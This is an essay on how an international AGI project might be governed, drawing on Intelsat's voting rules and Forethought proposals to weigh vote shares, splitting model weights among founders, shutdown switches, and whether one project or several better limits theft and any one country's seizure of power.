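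The right to stop a project is useful only if there is time to use it. If the first atomic bomb had ignited the atmosphere, nobody could have halted the test. Steps that could cause immediate and irreversible harm therefore need a stricter rule for consent before they begin, while a majority could approve steps that are easy to undo.

The table also assumes that members judge honestly and learn something new after the project starts. In practice, members who voted for a project may be reluctant to admit a mistake, and a member who can stop it could demand favours in return for letting it continue.

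Time limits can reduce this kind of bargaining power. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat, the American-led organisation that built the first global communications satellite network, used one. Under Intelsat's original 1964 agreements, the United States had 60.1 percent of the votes, but important decisions also needed 12.5 percent from other members. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so if all three sided with the United States, the European members could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, Intelsat made most of its decisions unanimously.

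### An Intelsat for AI

Proposals for a joint AI project often take CERN, the European physics laboratory, as their model. CERN gives every member state one vote in its governing council and must publish its research results. Publishing results suits basic science, but it would be dangerous for a project trying to stop others from copying its work. Forethought prefers Intelsat, partly because AGI would probably have mainly commercial uses.

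Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, five years after it began, and had almost no international competition for over a decade. This shows that countries can share control of a commercially and strategically important technology. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a failed satellite did not threaten every member.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model to AI. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and members would need its permission for very large training runs elsewhere. Other countries could buy shares in the project. Countries that stayed out but followed its limits would receive some of the profits.

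The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine).

The proposal's draft treaty omits this second condition and requires only two thirds of the votes. The other founders would together hold 15 percent of the shares, and 10 percent would go to countries that follow the limits. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale, but shares bought by companies would carry no votes. If unsold shares also carried no votes, the United States would start with at least 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent. It could make even the major decisions alone until other countries bought more shares.

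The draft's list of major decisions also omits starting a training run, although development would have to follow a safety policy approved by two thirds of the votes. This omission matters if a model could cause harm before anyone formally deployed it. Both gaps would be easy to fix, and the note's author expects many of the details to be wrong. But the gaps show how one missing clause could remove the main limit on the project's strongest member.

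The proposal also has technical safeguards against a takeover. The project would encrypt each model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and divide them among the founders so that nobody could use them unless six agreed. If each founder had an independent 10 percent chance of letting a thief obtain its part, a thief who needed six parts would succeed about 0.006 percent of the time. If every founder instead kept a complete copy, the chance that at least one leaked would be 61 percent.

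Dividing the weights also allows for members who are absent or refuse to cooperate. If each founder were unavailable 10 percent of the time, a rule requiring all nine would fail 61 percent of the time, compared with 0.8 percent for a rule requiring any six. But the project has to reassemble the weights to run the model, so the data centre could still be a weak point.

The leaders of every founding country would also have switches that could shut down the data centres. If any country could use them alone, and each had a 2 percent chance per year of doing so wrongly, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be 17 percent a year. Requiring two countries to agree would cut it to 1.3 percent, but a country that noticed a real danger could no longer act alone.

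### One project or several

A joint project reduces racing among the countries and companies that join it. Forethought's note argues that a large lead over competitors would give the project time to slow down or pause at dangerous moments. To gain that lead, the project might pay for training runs three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. This could bring AGI sooner, which the note treats as acceptable in return for more control over how AGI develops.

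Countries outside the project might respond by speeding up. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* raises this possibility for China and concludes that the overall effect on racing is unclear.

It is also unclear whether one project would be safer from theft. A single project could spend more on security, and several projects with equally dangerous models would be only as secure as the weakest. But one project would be a more valuable target and might provoke larger and earlier attacks. It might also have just as many components to protect.

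When there are several projects, they can notice each other's mistakes. Anthropic began the review that uncovered its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. A single project would have to create independent checks internally. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends internal auditors and a team that estimates the risk of catastrophe separately from the people managing that risk. These measures are worthwhile, but auditors who work for the same organisation may share its assumptions or hesitate to challenge its leaders.

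The most serious objection is that whoever controlled a single project might use it to seize power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first successful project could become a world government in practice. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, which deliberately presents only the case against centralising power, argues that several projects could greatly reduce this danger.

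An invented example shows how to compare these risks. Suppose each of five competing projects has an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance that at least one does is 9.6 percent. A single project, with less pressure to hurry, would have a 1 percent chance. Assume that a permanent seizure of power would be equally bad and could happen only if there were one project. The single project is then safer if the chance of a seizure is below 8.7 percent.

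If the five projects used the same methods and would all fail for the same reasons, their total risk would be only 2 percent. The single project would then be safer only if the chance of a seizure was below about 1 percent. This part of the case for merging the competing projects gets weaker the more they depend on the same techniques and contractors.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively leans against centralising AI development in the West because of the risk of concentrated power. Forethought's 2026 note tentatively leans towards an international project, partly because other countries could restrain the United States. The two positions are compatible if those restraints work, so a missing voting condition matters a great deal.

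The note also proposes that members replace the original agreement within five years of achieving AGI, or by 2045 if that comes first. Intelsat's members did something similar with agreements that took effect in 1973 and capped the American share of the vote at 40 percent. But a country that controlled AGI might be much harder to hold to a promise to renegotiate than the United States was when the project was a satellite network. The other members would be safer if they settled the permanent limits on that country's power before the project succeeded.

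Organisers could also centralise only the most dangerous work. One project might carry out all the largest training runs, while competing companies turned the resulting models into products. This would remove the race to train the largest model without giving one organisation control over every use of AI. However, a theft or a training mistake at that one project could still affect everyone. The other members would also need a reliable way to keep the project within its limits.
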